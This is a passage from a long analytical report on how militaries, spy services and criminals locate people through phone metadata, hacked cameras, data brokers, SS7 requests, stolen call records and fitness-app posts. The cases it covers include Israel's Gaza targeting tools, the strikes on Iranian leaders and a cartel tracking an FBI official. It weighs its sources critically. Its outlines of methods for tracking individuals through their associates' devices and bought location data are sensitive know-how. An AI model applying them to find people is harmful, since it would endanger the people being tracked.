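The Israeli military told the Guardian in 2024 that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources" and said it was not a list of people eligible for attack. Its directives require analysts to verify each target independently, and commanders to weigh the expected civilian harm of each strike.

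This is hard to reconcile with the 2023 presentation, in which one of the military's officers described software that rates how likely people are to be associated with a militant group. Both sides agree that a person approved each strike, but they disagree about whether that person checked anything. The directives are evidence of what the military told its analysts to do, while the officers were describing what they themselves did.

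The argument resumed in September 2026 with *NAZA*, a documentary by Abraham and Rachel Szor named after the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. Abraham and Szor (2026) write in *'NAZA'* that they interviewed 24 soldiers, most of them intelligence officers, on condition of anonymity. The IDF replied that nobody could verify whether the interviewees had served, and that only humans select and approve strikes.

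The Israeli military issued a longer rebuttal on October 1. Ben Kimon (2026) reports in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film* that the military said AI "has never independently selected targets" and described Lavender as a database that assists analysts. This claim is narrower than the 2024 denial, because a program could score everyone in Gaza without independently selecting anyone. The military also denied ever giving automatic approval to kill a fixed number of civilians per strike, such as 20 for a junior operative.

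The military's criticism of the film's evidence is stronger. According to i24NEWS's *The tragic consequences of war do not justify distorting the facts* (2026), the military objected that the film cites no directives or records and gives no dates, places or casualty figures for the strikes it describes. It added that intelligence officers see only the early stages of targeting, so they may not know about precautions that others took later. The military relied on an employee's account of a public screening because the filmmakers had declined to give it a copy.

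Relying on anonymous sources is a weakness, but Sophia Goodfriend reported in the London Review of Books that her own sources had confirmed the wide use of Lavender, The Gospel and a tracking tool called "Where's Daddy?". The programs' existence is therefore well supported. The error rate and the 20-second check are less certain because they depend on a few people's recollections, and practice may have differed between units and changed after the first weeks.

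The military could resolve much of this by publishing its audit sample or its review logs. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from the British defense think tank RUSI, argues that outsiders can't fully judge the claims without access to the systems, though the evidence suggests that Israel used AI more for speed than for accuracy.

### The wrong person and the wrong place

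Lavender's 10% error rate covers only people wrongly marked as militants. A strike can also go wrong because the marked person is somewhere else. According to Abraham's sources, a location tool called "Where's Daddy?" tracked marked people and signaled when they entered their family's home. The sources said the army usually bombed them there at night, because they were easiest to find at home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the Israeli military uses a tool with this function but could not establish how it works.

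Abraham and Szor write that in many cases the target turned out not to be in the house. According to Screen Daily, a film trade magazine, the film's interviewees also describe bombings of the wrong house and an accepted error rate of 15%, but the magazine doesn't explain what counted as an error. Human Rights Watch says such mistakes can be expected because people in a war change phones and numbers, pass them on or lose them, and because neither cell towers nor GPS data locate a phone precisely enough for a strike.

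The same weakness affects estimates of who else is nearby. The Israeli military tracked more than a million phones to see whether residents had left each of 620 blocks in Gaza. With the power cut and the network damaged, many phones would have gone offline while their owners stayed, so a crowded block could look empty.

Better tracking doesn't make up for bad classification. Suppose that 90% of the people on a target list are militants and that the tracking tool locates people correctly 80% of the time. Then 72% of strikes hit a militant, 18% hit a place where the militant is absent, and 8% hit someone who should not have been on the list. The remaining 2% are aimed at a wrongly listed person who isn't there. If tracking accuracy improves to 95%, the share of strikes that hit a wrongly listed person rises to 9.5%. If Tomas had driven for a commander instead of a shipping director, his movements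 and contacts could have put him on such a list, and an accurate tracker would have made his death more likely.

The phones of people around a target can also reveal the target's location. Balmer (2026) reports in the Reuters article *Israeli whistleblowers detail Gaza civilian toll in Venice film* that officers described a targeting system fed by thousands of hacked phones. They said that the words "daddy's home", picked up by a child's phone, would be enough to trigger an airstrike. This example involves the content of a conversation, not metadata, but the method resembles the reported tracking of Iranian leaders through their guards' phones.

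## How Israel tracked Iranian leaders through their guards

The best documented case of finding people through their associates comes from Israel's two recent wars with Iran. In June 2025, and again from February 2026, Israeli forces tracked guards and drivers to locate Iranian leaders who carried no phones. Most of the public evidence comes from three newspaper investigations that rely heavily on anonymous officials.

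### The bunker meeting

*Targeting Iran's leaders, Israel found a weak link*, a New York Times report carried by Deccan Herald in August 2025, draws on interviews with 16 Iranian and Israeli officials and officers. On June 16, the fourth day of the war, Iran's Supreme National Security Council held an emergency meeting in a bunker 100 feet (30 meters) under a mountainside in western Tehran. Only the participants knew the time and place. President Masoud Pezeshkian and the others arrived in separate cars, without phones. Soon after the meeting began, Israeli jets dropped six bombs on the bunker's entrances and exits. Everyone inside survived, but the blasts killed a few guards outside.

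Iranian officials later concluded that Israel had found the meeting by hacking the phones of the leaders' bodyguards, who were waiting outside. According to the same report, guards' phones also helped Israel find two nuclear scientists, Mohammad Mehdi Tehranchi and Fereydoun Abbasi, whom it killed in the first days of the war. Sasan Karimi, a former Iranian deputy vice president, said that Israel traced most of its targets through the phones of their guards, drivers and other people they dealt with.

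A guard's phone is unusually revealing because the guard's job is to be wherever the leader is. Khamenei, fearing assassins on the ground, had ordered large contingents of bodyguards, and each extra guard gave Israel another phone to try to track. An Israeli defense official called this "a weakness that we imposed on them".

The phones showed where people were, but Israel had chosen whom to kill in a separate process. A team reviewed files on 400 scientists and cut the list to 100, mainly using documents that the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence agency, had stolen from an Iranian nuclear archive in 2018. This process was much slower and better documented than Lavender's scoring, as officers described it. Iran says Israel killed 13 scientists.

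The New York Times report doesn't mention AI, but an intelligence officer who helped choose targets told the Associated Press that Israel had used the latest AI since October 2024 to sift the data it had collected (Euronews, *Israel's spy agency used AI and smuggled-in drones to prepare attack*, 2025). The officer's job was to list Iranian generals and where they worked and spent their free time. Another official said the Mossad also relied on spies to identify scientists and members of the Revolutionary Guard, the force that controls Iran's missiles. The Associated Press could not verify some of these claims.

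### Why the phone ban wasn't enough

Iran banned smartphones for many officials in sensitive jobs in 2024, after Israel detonated bombs hidden in the pagers of Hezbollah, Iran's Lebanese ally. The ban didn't cover the officials' guards. According to the New York Times, after the first day of the June war guards could carry only walkie-talkies, and only team leaders who didn't travel with the officials could have cellphones. Somebody broke the rule and took a phone to the council meeting.

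Public reports suggest a slightly different sequence. Iran International's *Iran bans use of internet-connected devices by officials and security staff* (2025) dates the news of a ban by Iran's Cyber Security Command to June 17, the day after the bunker strike. The ban covered officials and their security teams, and Telangana Today's *Fearing Israel's digital tracking, Iran prohibits phones and laptops for officials* (2025) lists phones, smart watches and laptops among the devices. An earlier internal order may have existed, but the guards at the bunker may also have had less clear instructions than officials later suggested.

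Israeli officials admitted that the crackdown on guards' phones had hurt their intelligence gathering, but they called the setback temporary. One told the Washington Post that a guard who can't use a phone on the job will check it as soon as the shift ends, because "Nobody can live in a bubble". *Israel targets Iran’s leaders with lethal expertise using new AI platform*, the Post's March 2026 report as carried by the Philadelphia Inquirer, gives no figures for how much intelligence Israel lost or how quickly it recovered.

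The explanation is plausible, though. A phone that a guard uses only off duty still reveals roughly where he lives and when he works. It doesn't show where the leader is during the shift, so Israel would have needed another source for that, and it had one that didn't depend on the guards' phones.

### The killing of Ali Khamenei

On the morning of February 28, 2026, Israeli missiles hit the leadership compound near Pasteur Street in Tehran, killing Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei and many of Iran's top commanders. *Years of surveillance, minutes of execution* (2026), a Financial Times report republished by the Irish Times, describes how Israel prepared for the strike. Israel had hacked nearly all of Tehran's traffic cameras years earlier and was sending the images to servers in Israel. One camera showed where the guards and drivers of senior officials parked their own cars. Israel then used "complex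 algorithms" to expand its files on these men with their addresses, working hours, routes to work and, most importantly, whom they usually protected.

Khamenei's address was no secret, according to the Israeli journalist Ronen Bergman, quoted in *What we know about Khamenei's killing one week on* (Bar, 2026). Israel still needed to know when he would be there, and with whom. If the men who usually guard a particular general park near Pasteur Street on a Saturday morning, the general is probably coming too.

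Israel also applied social network analysis, a mathematical method for studying networks of contacts, to billions of data points. A person familiar with its use said it revealed unexpected centers of decision-making and new people to watch or kill. Such an analysis would highlight, for example, someone who holds no high office but whom many commanders consult.

The Washington Post's sources also described a new, classified AI platform that searched data from Iran for clues to leaders' locations and behavior. The data came from street cameras, payment platforms, internet hubs and the security forces' own databases. The sources called the platform one of the most consequential espionage advances of the past decade, but did not say what kind of model it uses, what it gives analysts or how often it is right.

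Iran had built some of these sources to control its own people. It had routed the country's internet traffic through central hubs so that it could shut the network down. A former Western intelligence official told the Post that a hidden intrusion into those hubs would expose the messages of guards, advisers and relatives, but did not say that Israel had carried one out.

Before a strike of this kind, Israeli military doctrine requires two senior officers, working separately, to confirm that the target is present and who is with them. Two people told the Financial Times that Israel had information from hacked cameras and phone networks, and one of them said it showed senior officials heading to the compound. Both said the Americans had something more concrete, a human source. The CIA declined to comment. Israel also disrupted parts of about a dozen nearby phone towers so that anyone calling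 to warn the guards would find the line busy.

The table divides the reported steps by how Israel or the United States carried them out.

| Step | Reported means | Type | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locating the June 2025 council meeting | Guards' phones | Hacking | New York Times |
| Watching guards and their cars | Traffic cameras | Hacking | Financial Times |
| Learning leaders' fallback sites | Iranian security databases | Hacking | Washington Post |
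| Working out guards' homes, shifts and routes | "Complex algorithms" | Software | Financial Times |
| Finding influential people | Social network analysis | Software | Financial Times |
| Searching the data for leaders' movements | Classified AI platform | Software | Washington Post |
| Choosing which scientists to kill | Review of files | People | New York Times |
| Confirming Khamenei's meeting | Cameras, phone networks, CIA source | Hacking and people | Financial Times |

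All the software in the table depends on stolen data. None of the three investigations attributes the final confirmation to AI.

### How "algorithms" became "AI"

The Irish Times' version of the Financial Times report mentions algorithms twice but never AI. Berman (2026), in *Israel hacked Tehran traffic cameras to track Khamenei ahead of assassination*, summarized the report for The Times of Israel and wrote that Israel had used "AI tools and algorithms". Ynet's *The first AI war* describes "AI-based algorithms" working out the guards' schedules and commutes. *AI-Driven Surveillance Enables Assassination of Iran's Supreme Leader* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database run by the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, infers the use of AI from the phrase "complex algorithms" and calls the AI system's role "pivotal". These three accounts don't independently confirm that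 Israel used AI, because the first two draw on the same newspaper report and the OECD entry only infers it.

Israel very probably did use AI on this material. Following particular cars through years of video from a whole city would require software that recognizes vehicles or plates, which normally relies on machine learning. The Associated Press and the Washington Post also cited officials who explicitly mentioned AI. But Israeli and American forces used algorithms to combine intelligence long before the current AI boom, as RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* points out, and network analysis doesn't need a modern model.

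### Was AI decisive?

Most of the evidence suggests that Israel could find Khamenei well before the February strike that killed him. Israeli officials told the Post that they had monitored his almost weekly meetings with his closest advisers for much of the previous year. AI may have helped with that monitoring. The intelligence was good enough for officials to raise the possibility of striking the group before the June 2025 war, but Israel and the United States agreed to put the nuclear program first. More than half a dozen current and former Israeli intelligence officials told the Financial Times that the killing was a political decision and not simply a technological achievement.

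Khamenei and his commanders also made the strike easier by continuing to meet above ground in central Tehran, even though negotiations had stalled and the United States had assembled a huge force nearby. "Nobody can explain it," a senior Israeli security official told the Post. A person interviewed by the Financial Times said Israel's bombs could not have reached Khamenei in either of his two bunkers.

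The officials' accounts also differ in places. *How CIA intelligence enabled the strike that killed Iran's supreme leader* (2026), a New York Times report published in The Irish Times, says the CIA learned of the Saturday morning meeting and told Israel. The Post reports that Israel obtained intelligence that an evening meeting had moved to the morning. Both could be true, but each credits a different country. Accounts also differ on how Israel killed Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the Revolutionary Guard's aerospace force, in June 2025. The New York Times places him in a bunker with his leadership team, while a former Israeli officer told the Post that Israel adjusted the strike as he moved from an office to a nearby apartment.

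Officials on both sides had reasons to stress technology. A former French officer quoted by Bar described the details of covert operations as "a major communications battleground". President Donald Trump wrote that Khamenei couldn't avoid America's "Highly Sophisticated Tracking Systems", according to Al-Monitor's *'Thought they'd never be caught'* (2026). Such claims impress enemies and draw attention away from human agents who may still be in place. Ahmad Vahidi, a Revolutionary Guard general, also said in 2025 that Israel got most of its intelligence from technology, which is less embarrassing for Iran than admitting to traitors. Iran has nevertheless arrested dozens of suspected spies. In July 2026 its foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said that the breach behind the strikes on the leadership "likely still exists". Israel National News' *Iran FM admits suspected Israeli intelligence leak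 inside regime likely still exists* (2026) treats this as a sign that Tehran fears a leak from within.

One strike appears to have missed its targets. In early March 2026, Israel bombed the Qom headquarters of the Assembly of Experts, the body that chooses the supreme leader. Israel said it had struck when dozens of members were expected there, but they were meeting online and none were hurt. An Israeli defense official later told the Post that the aim was to stop the meeting, not to kill the members. If that is true, the strike is little evidence of how well Israel could track them. Otherwise, Israel failed to learn that the meeting had moved online, despite the AI platform and the hacked data.

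The method Israel used in Tehran is older than modern AI. The CIA found Osama bin Laden, al-Qaeda's leader, by tracking a courier (Ynet, *Hasn't used a phone, computer for over 150 days*, 2026). Prisoners mentioned the courier's alias in the years after the September 11 attacks, but the agency didn't learn his real name until about 2007. In 2010 it followed him to a walled house in Abbottabad, Pakistan, which had no phone or internet connection. US forces killed bin Laden there in May 2011, though the CIA had never confirmed a sighting of him in the house.

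The CIA's search took most of a decade and found one man, while the Israeli military said by late March 2026 that it had killed more than 250 senior Iranian officials in the month since Khamenei's death. That difference in speed and scale is the strongest argument that AI mattered. Raz Zimmt, a former Israeli intelligence officer who now directs Iran research at an Israeli institute, told the Post that AI let Israel use data that had always been available but "was previously impossible to process".

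As a rough calculation, if each of those 250 officials had four guards, and an analyst needed half a day a week to keep up with each guard's records, the work would occupy about 100 analysts full-time. A large intelligence service could manage that in a war. Watching all the video to produce the records would take far more people, so software was probably indispensable for that step. But the 250 is the Israeli military's own count, and nobody has published the number of failed attempts. After Iran's air defenses collapsed, Israeli jets and drones also patrolled constantly, which must have made it much easier to strike people once Israel had found them.

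### A successor without a phone

Khamenei's son and successor, Mojtaba, has gone much further than a phone ban. The Times of London reported in the summer of 2026 that he had apparently not used a phone or computer for about 150 days and was staying underground. Israel Hayom's *The hunt for Iran's hidden Supreme Leader* (2026), which summarizes the report, says the Mossad and the CIA now depend on human sources to find him. Rami Igra, a former Mossad official quoted by Ynet, thinks Mojtaba may be sending paper notes through several layers of couriers.

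Couriers can be followed too, as bin Laden's was, but Mojtaba Khamenei's couriers have reason to be more careful. Avner Avraham, a former Mossad agent, told the newspaper that Khamenei also uses body doubles, so the people who bring his food may not know whether they are serving the real leader. A former US defense official doubted that American agents could do much in Iran, where the United States has had little access for 40 years.

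It is too early to call this a successful defense, because some intelligence officers suspect that he died in the February strike or soon after. Hiding also makes a head of state harder to reach. NDTV, citing CBS News, reported that American proposals for a peace deal were slow to reach him and that Washington waited a long time for replies.

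## Location and phone data used against soldiers, officials and informants

Mojtaba Khamenei has apparently given up phones, but US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, lets its personnel there, including those fighting Iran, carry personal smartphones, with limits on sharing their location. Adversaries have tried to exploit those phones, and other people are at risk too. Armies, spies and criminals have bought location data, queried phone networks, stolen call records and read what people posted about themselves. Reporters and officials have documented the exposure well, but there is less proof that it harmed anyone. Hardly any of the accounts mention AI, so they mainly show how much data AI could use.

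### Location data bought from brokers

In written answers to the office of Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator from Oregon, Central Command confirmed on April 14, 2026 that it had received multiple reports of adversaries exploiting commercial location data "to target or surveil US personnel in theater". Senator Ron Wyden's office (2026) published the answers on May 28 with a letter from 14 members of Congress of both parties, who said this was the first time the Pentagon had confirmed such use against US troops in an active war zone.

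Central Command's written answer is strong evidence because the command is responsible for the troops, but it is vaguer than the coverage suggests. The command said it had received reports, but it did not name a country, an attack or a number of people. Its phrase "target or surveil" could cover anything from watching a base to aiming a missile at it. The headline and opening of the lawmakers' press release, *Foreign Adversaries Are Using Commercial Location Data to Target U.S. Servicemembers* (2026), omit these qualifications, though the release later quotes the command's wording. Sherman (2026), in *Iran War Shows Adversaries Can Exploit Big Data, Too*, infers that the adversary was probably Iran, or failing that China or Russia. The lawmakers asked for details but did not get them, and the command told Stars and Stripes, a newspaper for the US military, that it had nothing to add.

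An anonymous US official quoted in the Financial Times' *US military smartphones targeted through roaming and ad tech* (2026) said that people linked to Iran had abused advertising databases to track phones in Iraqi Kurdistan, reportedly to find hotels that housed US government staff and contractors. Iran and its allied militias hit several hotels in Iraq, Bahrain and elsewhere in the Gulf, injuring some Americans. Nobody has shown publicly that advertising data led to any of those strikes.

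There is better evidence that such data can reveal troops. In 2016 a contractor showed US special operations commanders how commercial data traced phones from their own bases to an abandoned cement factory in Syria, which American and allied forces were reportedly using as a staging area. In 2024 journalists obtained a free sample from a US data broker, with 3 billion location points from 11 million devices. They found 12,313 devices that seemed to spend time at or near at least 11 military sites in Germany, and followed some of them off base. Some of these devices probably belonged to cleaners, suppliers or neighbors, so the number overstates how many soldiers were exposed. But a hostile government could buy much more data than the free sample contained. In September 2026, Wyden and Pat Harrigan, a Republican congressman and former special forces officer, told the Pentagon's inspector general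 that location data from US bases was still on sale, possibly from personal phones (Wyden and Harrigan, 2026).

The clearest documented use of AI in the trade in open data during the Iran war involved military equipment. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chinese firms market Iran war intelligence ‘exposing’ U.S. forces* (2026) reports that posts about American bases, aircraft and carrier groups spread on Western and Chinese social media when the war began. Sherman describes one of the Chinese firms, MizarVision, which uses AI to sift Western and Chinese data and catalog aircraft, missile defenses and ships. Aircraft and ships are much easier to recognize than people, and neither account says the firm used phone records.

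### Location requests sent through phone networks

The Financial Times also reported on a wave of location requests sent through SS7, the old signaling system that links phone networks. Data from the Mobile Surveillance Monitor, a research project on phone espionage, showed networks in the region fending off requests for the positions of particular roaming phones. The requests came in the weeks before the US-Israeli attack in late February and in the first days of the war. Two security experts who reviewed the data said it suggested a coordinated campaign.

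Gary Miller, a senior research fellow at Citizen Lab, linked at least some of the blocked requests to an Iranian phone operator. He said they shared a technical fingerprint with several others and were aimed at specific devices. But Miller founded the Mobile Surveillance Monitor, according to NDTV's *How Iran Used Data Roaming, Ad Tech To Track US Military Personnel*, so his analysis is not an independent check on its data. Gulf officials also suspected Iran or its allies, according to a person familiar with the matter. Iran's embassy in London did not immediately respond to the newspaper.

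Because blocked requests return no location, the data is good evidence that somebody tried to find these phones, but not that they succeeded. Other requests may have got through, and Miller is certain that Iran can obtain continuous location information this way. L'Orient Today's *Tehran allegedly tracked US phones in the Middle East* notes that no specific Iranian attack on US troops has been tied to the tracking.

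An anonymous US official told the Financial Times that any claim that data tracking played a significant role in the attacks was "a departure from the facts". The official offered no evidence and had an obvious reason to deny that the military had failed to protect its people. The denial also does not rule out a minor role. Still, it is plausible, because Iran had easier ways to find targets. A missile hit the Crowne Plaza hotel in Manama, Bahrain's capital, and a public database of US government spending lists the hotel's contracts to provide lodging and laundry to the Defense Department. Experts also pointed to human spotters, and to hotel reviews and Facebook posts that some personnel wrote during their deployments.

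An SS7 request has to specify a phone by its number or its SIM card's identity, so whoever sent these requests must already have had a list. Someone did have the numbers of some American troops. Stars and Stripes reported that service members assigned to units in the Middle East received threatening messages, some of them on WhatsApp, saying that they were under surveillance and that drones and missiles could hit them. The messages appeared to come from Handala Hack, a hacker group linked to Iran. This doesn't show that the same people sent the location requests, and the claim of surveillance may have been false.

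None of the published accounts mention AI, and sending the requests doesn't require it. The technique is old, though Nikita Shah, a researcher at a Washington think tank, told the New York Times that the campaign marked "a step up in sophistication" for Iran, which may be true of its scale or coordination. Citizen Lab began investigating coordinated tracking of this kind in late 2024, after finding unusual events in the logs of phone-network firewalls. AI would be more useful for compiling the list of phones beforehand, since agents like the one that Chen and colleagues tested can collect contact details from public pages.

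### Stolen call records and personnel files

A thief who copies a phone company's records gets years of contacts for everyone in them, including people the thief has no interest in yet. Salt Typhoon, a hacking group that US officials say works for the Chinese state, broke into at least nine American phone companies over about two years. China denies involvement. The hackers took call logs, a limited number of private communications, and some information about court-ordered surveillance requests, according to an FBI notice described in Nextgov's *FBI asks public for tips about Salt Typhoon telecom hacks* (2025). A foreign spy service could learn from the information about those requests which of its agents the Americans were watching.

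Officials' estimates of the theft's size have become somewhat more precise. In December 2024 a senior US official told reporters that the hackers had taken "a large number" of Americans' metadata, though not every cell phone's (Claims Journal, 2024). An FBI official said the same week that most of the people affected were probably in the Washington area (Axios, *Telcos struggle to boot Chinese hackers from networks*, 2024). By February 2026 the FBI's figure was "well over a million Americans directly" (Nextgov, *Chinese telecom hackers likely holding stolen data 'in perpetuity' for later attempts*, 2026).

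A call log also lists the people at the other end, so the theft exposed more people than those directly affected. As a rough illustration, suppose that 600,000 of the people whose logs were taken live in the Washington area, which has about six million residents. That is one resident in ten. For an official with 20 local contacts, the formula that Radaelli and colleagues used would then give an 88% chance that the hackers had taken at least one contact's log. That log would show when the two had called each other, even if the official's own records were safe. The true chance could be higher or lower, since people's contacts aren't a random sample of a city.

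The theft is well established, but its consequences are not. The FBI official quoted by Nextgov said that the data "could be used for surveillance" and that China would "presumably" keep it forever and combine it with everything else it steals. No official has publicly described China using these records to locate or recruit a particular person, or analyzing them with AI. The exposure also seems likely to last. In Claims Journal's *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (2026), Ryan Gallagher writes that the government had been warned four years earlier of "perilous" weaknesses in the country's phone networks. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds*, reports that three Chinese state-owned companies still had equipment and data-center space in the United States, and that one of their networks appeared in routes to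 Salt Typhoon's servers.

Between 2014 and 2015, hackers whom American officials believed to be Chinese stole background-check files on 21.5 million people from the US government's personnel office. Zach Dorfman reported in Foreign Policy in December 2020 that Chinese intelligence had been quickly identifying undercover CIA officers as they arrived in countries in Africa and Europe, in some cases as soon as they passed passport control. Current and former officials told him they believed China had done this by searching and combining stolen data.

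A missing record can also be revealing. The CIA kept its own personnel files, so an embassy employee who claimed to work for the State Department but was missing from the department's stolen records might well be a spy. The Washington Post reported in 2015 that the CIA had pulled officers out of the Beijing embassy for this reason. Both stories rely on unnamed American officials, who could see that their officers had lost their cover but could only infer how. Neither story depends on AI, since checking an arriving passenger's name against a list is ordinary database work. A model could help with harder matches, such as when a name has different spellings or two people share it.

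### What people post themselves

Some of the most revealing records are free. Strava, an app for logging runs and bicycle rides, lets users publish their routes. *How a Fitness Tracking App Exposed U.S. Military Secrets* (Meyer, 2018) describes how, in January 2018, a world map of Strava users' activity turned out to show the outlines of US military bases. The Pentagon then restricted its personnel's use of location features.

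Eight years later, the British broadcaster Sky News found more than 1,300 Strava users who had logged workouts at military sites in Central Command's region. *US bases, troops are once again being exposed by Strava* (Slayton, 2026) summarizes the findings. At Muwaffaq Salti Air Base in Jordan, troops stopped posting runs in March 2026 and resumed in April, mostly around their barracks. In July, an Iranian attack on the base's housing killed three soldiers. In Bahrain, a Navy contractor whose runs were public left the US base after Iran attacked it. A few days later, Iran attacked the contractor's hotel.

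The evidence doesn't show that Strava data led to the attacks, and nobody outside Iran knows whether anyone there looked at it. Barracks stay in one place and are visible in satellite images, so Iran didn't need Strava to find them. Iran was also attacking many bases and hotels, so some of them would have had Strava users even if it never used the data. But the runs could have shown Iran that people were still living in those buildings in April, which a satellite image couldn't.

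The pattern is much the same in Europe, where reporters have done the finding and nobody has established any physical harm:

- **Belgium.** The newspaper De Morgen identified around 4,000 service members who had logged exercise since 2014 at sensitive Belgian and NATO sites, according to The Brussels Times' *Thousands of Belgian military personnel share sensitive data via running app Strava* (2026).
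- **Britain.** The i Paper found nearly 520 people at military sites, 110 of them at Faslane, the base for the country's nuclear-armed submarines, as Layton reported for the broadcaster LBC. Reporters traced one person to a particular submarine.
- **The Netherlands.** Peter Reesink, the head of military intelligence, had public activities on Strava from 2018 to 2025. De Volkskrant's reporters used them to work out where Reesink lived, writes Gore-Langton (2026), in *Military intelligence chief exposed his home address on Strava*.

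Bodyguards have exposed the leaders they protect in the same way. In October 2024 the French newspaper Le Monde identified members of the security teams of Joe Biden, Donald Trump, Emmanuel Macron and Vladimir Putin on Strava, and used their runs to reconstruct trips, including a private weekend Macron spent in Honfleur, Normandy. In July 2025 the Swedish newspaper Dagens Nyheter found that the prime minister's bodyguards had revealed his movements by posting their workouts. Israel reportedly had to hack Iranian guards' phones to get similar information. A guard's run is less useful than a phone's live location because it usually appears only after the guard has finished, but it can still show which hotels and holiday homes a leader tends to use.

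Stanislav Rzhitsky, a former Russian submarine commander with a public Strava profile, was shot dead while jogging in Krasnodar in July 2023. Ukrainians had accused him of a missile attack that killed 23 civilians. A few hours after the shooting, Kyrylo Budanov, then Ukraine's head of military intelligence, "liked" the last run on Rzhitsky's Strava page, according to the Global Investigative Journalism Network's *Running Into Open Secrets*. Budanov said his department had nothing to do with the attack. The killer could have learned the route from Strava or by watching Rzhitsky, who often ran in the same place.

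Making a Strava profile private offers little protection if the app itself leaks data. In September 2026 the Dutch investigative site Follow the Money reported that the travel app Polarsteps had left the data of nearly a million Belgian users accessible for months. According to The Brussels Times' *Sensitive data on Belgian military personnel exposed for months* (2026), the app's servers revealed much more than an ordinary user could see, in some cases including home and work addresses and family photos. Reporters could trace the movements of more than 30 service members.

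No one in these accounts is reported to have been found by AI. Reporters worked from routes that people had published, often under their own names. AI could increase the scale of this work. At the $2.24 per person that Thees and colleagues' agents cost in Switzerland, trying to identify all 1,300 Strava users in the Middle East would cost about $2,900. The agents might do better than they did in Switzerland because many Strava profiles include a name, but fewer deployed soldiers would have a home and workplace that a public register could confirm.

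### The cartel that followed an FBI official

The gravest reported harm came when a drug cartel used an official's phone data to find people who were talking to the FBI. The US Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Efforts to Mitigate the Effects* (2025) examines how well the FBI protects itself from what it calls ubiquitous technical surveillance, the mass collection and analysis of data to connect people with places, events and each other. Officials at the FBI and the CIA described the threat as "existential".

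In 2018, the FBI was working on the prosecution of Joaquín Guzmán, known as El Chapo, a leader of Mexico's Sinaloa cartel. Someone connected to the cartel contacted an FBI agent on the case and said the cartel had hired a hacker who offered a menu of services for exploiting phones and other devices.

According to this person, the hacker watched people going in and out of the US embassy in Mexico City and picked out "people of interest" for the cartel. One was the FBI's assistant legal attaché, an official posted to the embassy. The hacker used the attaché's phone number to obtain a record of calls made and received, along with the phone's location data. The FBI says the hacker then used Mexico City's camera system to follow the attaché around the city and identify the people the attaché met. The FBI agent on the case said the cartel used this information to intimidate, and sometimes kill,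 potential sources and cooperating witnesses.

The hacker used the attaché to find other people, much as someone could use Tomas, the invented driver, to find the director. The phone data and camera footage seem to have filled each other's gaps. A call log would miss an informant who never phoned the attaché, but a camera could film them together, even if the informant had left every device at home. The hacker could have used the phone's location to choose which cameras to check. The audit doesn't explain how the hacker identified the people on camera.

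The inspector general's office got this story from the FBI, which heard at least part of it from someone with links to the cartel. The claim that people were killed rests on the word of one case agent. The public version gives no names, dates or number of deaths, and it doesn't explain how the agent knew that these victims died because of the surveillance. The inspector general's office had also criticized the FBI's response to the threat as disjointed and inconsistent, which gave the bureau a reason to show that it understood the danger. But the agent was in a good position to know when witnesses in the case were threatened or killed, and official auditors repeated the account without questioning it.

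How the hacker got the phone data is also unclear. The main text of the audit says the hacker used the attaché's number to obtain the records, while an appendix refers to "compromising" the phone. Reuters first wrote that the cartel had hacked phones, then changed its headline to say that it had used phone data, according to a note in its article *Sinaloa cartel used phone data and surveillance cameras to find FBI informants* (2025). The difference matters because a secure handset would help against malware but wouldn't stop a bribed phone company employee from printing out the call log.

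The audit doesn't mention AI in this case, and one person watching the cameras could have followed the official. In a December 2022 memo reprinted in the audit, the inspector general's office warned that advances in data mining and facial recognition had made it easier than ever for hostile states, terrorists and criminals to identify FBI staff and operations. That was a general assessment based on interviews and wasn't tied to any particular incident. Software would matter most if a cartel wanted to follow everyone who left the embassy over a month, which would take many people to do by eye.

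Criminals can also find an informant without a hacker. The audit describes the head of an organized crime family who suspected an employee of informing for the FBI. The boss searched the employee's call logs for numbers that might belong to law enforcement. The audit mentions an online search for one of the numbers, but the result is blacked out in the public version.

### How Italian police found a CIA team by hand

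Police in Milan showed years earlier how much call records can reveal without AI. On February 17, 2003, a CIA team seized Hassan Mustafa Osama Nasr, an Egyptian cleric known as Abu Omar, on a street in Milan. The team drove him to Aviano, an air base used by the US military, and he was flown from there through Germany to Egypt. He said his jailers in Egypt tortured him. By the summer of 2005 the police had reconstructed the operation, largely from phone records, and a judge had issued the first arrest warrants. The European Court of Human Rights set out the police evidence in its 2016 ruling against Italy over the country's part in the affair.

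The police knew where and when the abduction had happened but not who had carried it out. They took the records of phones that had used the cells around the street and looked for SIM cards that had been in contact with one another several times shortly before the abduction. Some of these were registered under false names and went out of use within days. Some also moved toward Aviano, and on the way their users called the CIA's chief in Milan, the head of American security at the base, and numbers in Virginia, where the CIA has its headquarters. The police then compared the phones' movements with hotel stays, rental cars, flights and credit-card payments, and found the names the team had used and some real ones.

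In 2009 an Italian court convicted 23 Americans in their absence, 22 of them from the CIA. This is the best supported of these cases because the evidence held up at trial and on appeal. It harmed the CIA by making its officers' names public and putting them at risk of arrest if they traveled in Europe.

A detective could do each step by filtering a list, and no published account of the investigation mentions machine learning. The police also had advantages that a foreign spy service or a cartel usually lacks. They knew the exact street and hour, and they could order phone companies and hotels to hand over records. With one serious crime to solve, they could spend two years on it.

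A spy service that wanted to find every such team in a city, without a known crime to start from, would need software to search all the phones at once. It would face the base-rate problem that affected SKYNET, because tourist groups and visiting film crews also call mostly one another for a week or two and then stop using their local SIM cards.

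## What contracts and audits show about government use of bought data

The police in Milan could order phone companies and hotels to hand over their records. American agencies can often buy similar records, and they maintain that they don't need a warrant to do so, though critics disagree. US officials call these records commercially available information, meaning data that anyone can buy. Contracts, records requests, audits and sworn testimony show that dozens of agencies have bought such data, but contain much less about how often it led to the right person.

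### What an analyst can do with such a tool

Penlink's Webloc is the best documented of these tools because Citizen Lab collected its sales documents, contracts and release notes. An analyst can look up a phone's advertising ID to see where the phone has been over the past three years, or draw a boundary on a map, called a geofence, and list every device recorded inside it during a set time. Analysts can also search for devices that were in two or more chosen places, which helps when police have several crime scenes and no suspect.

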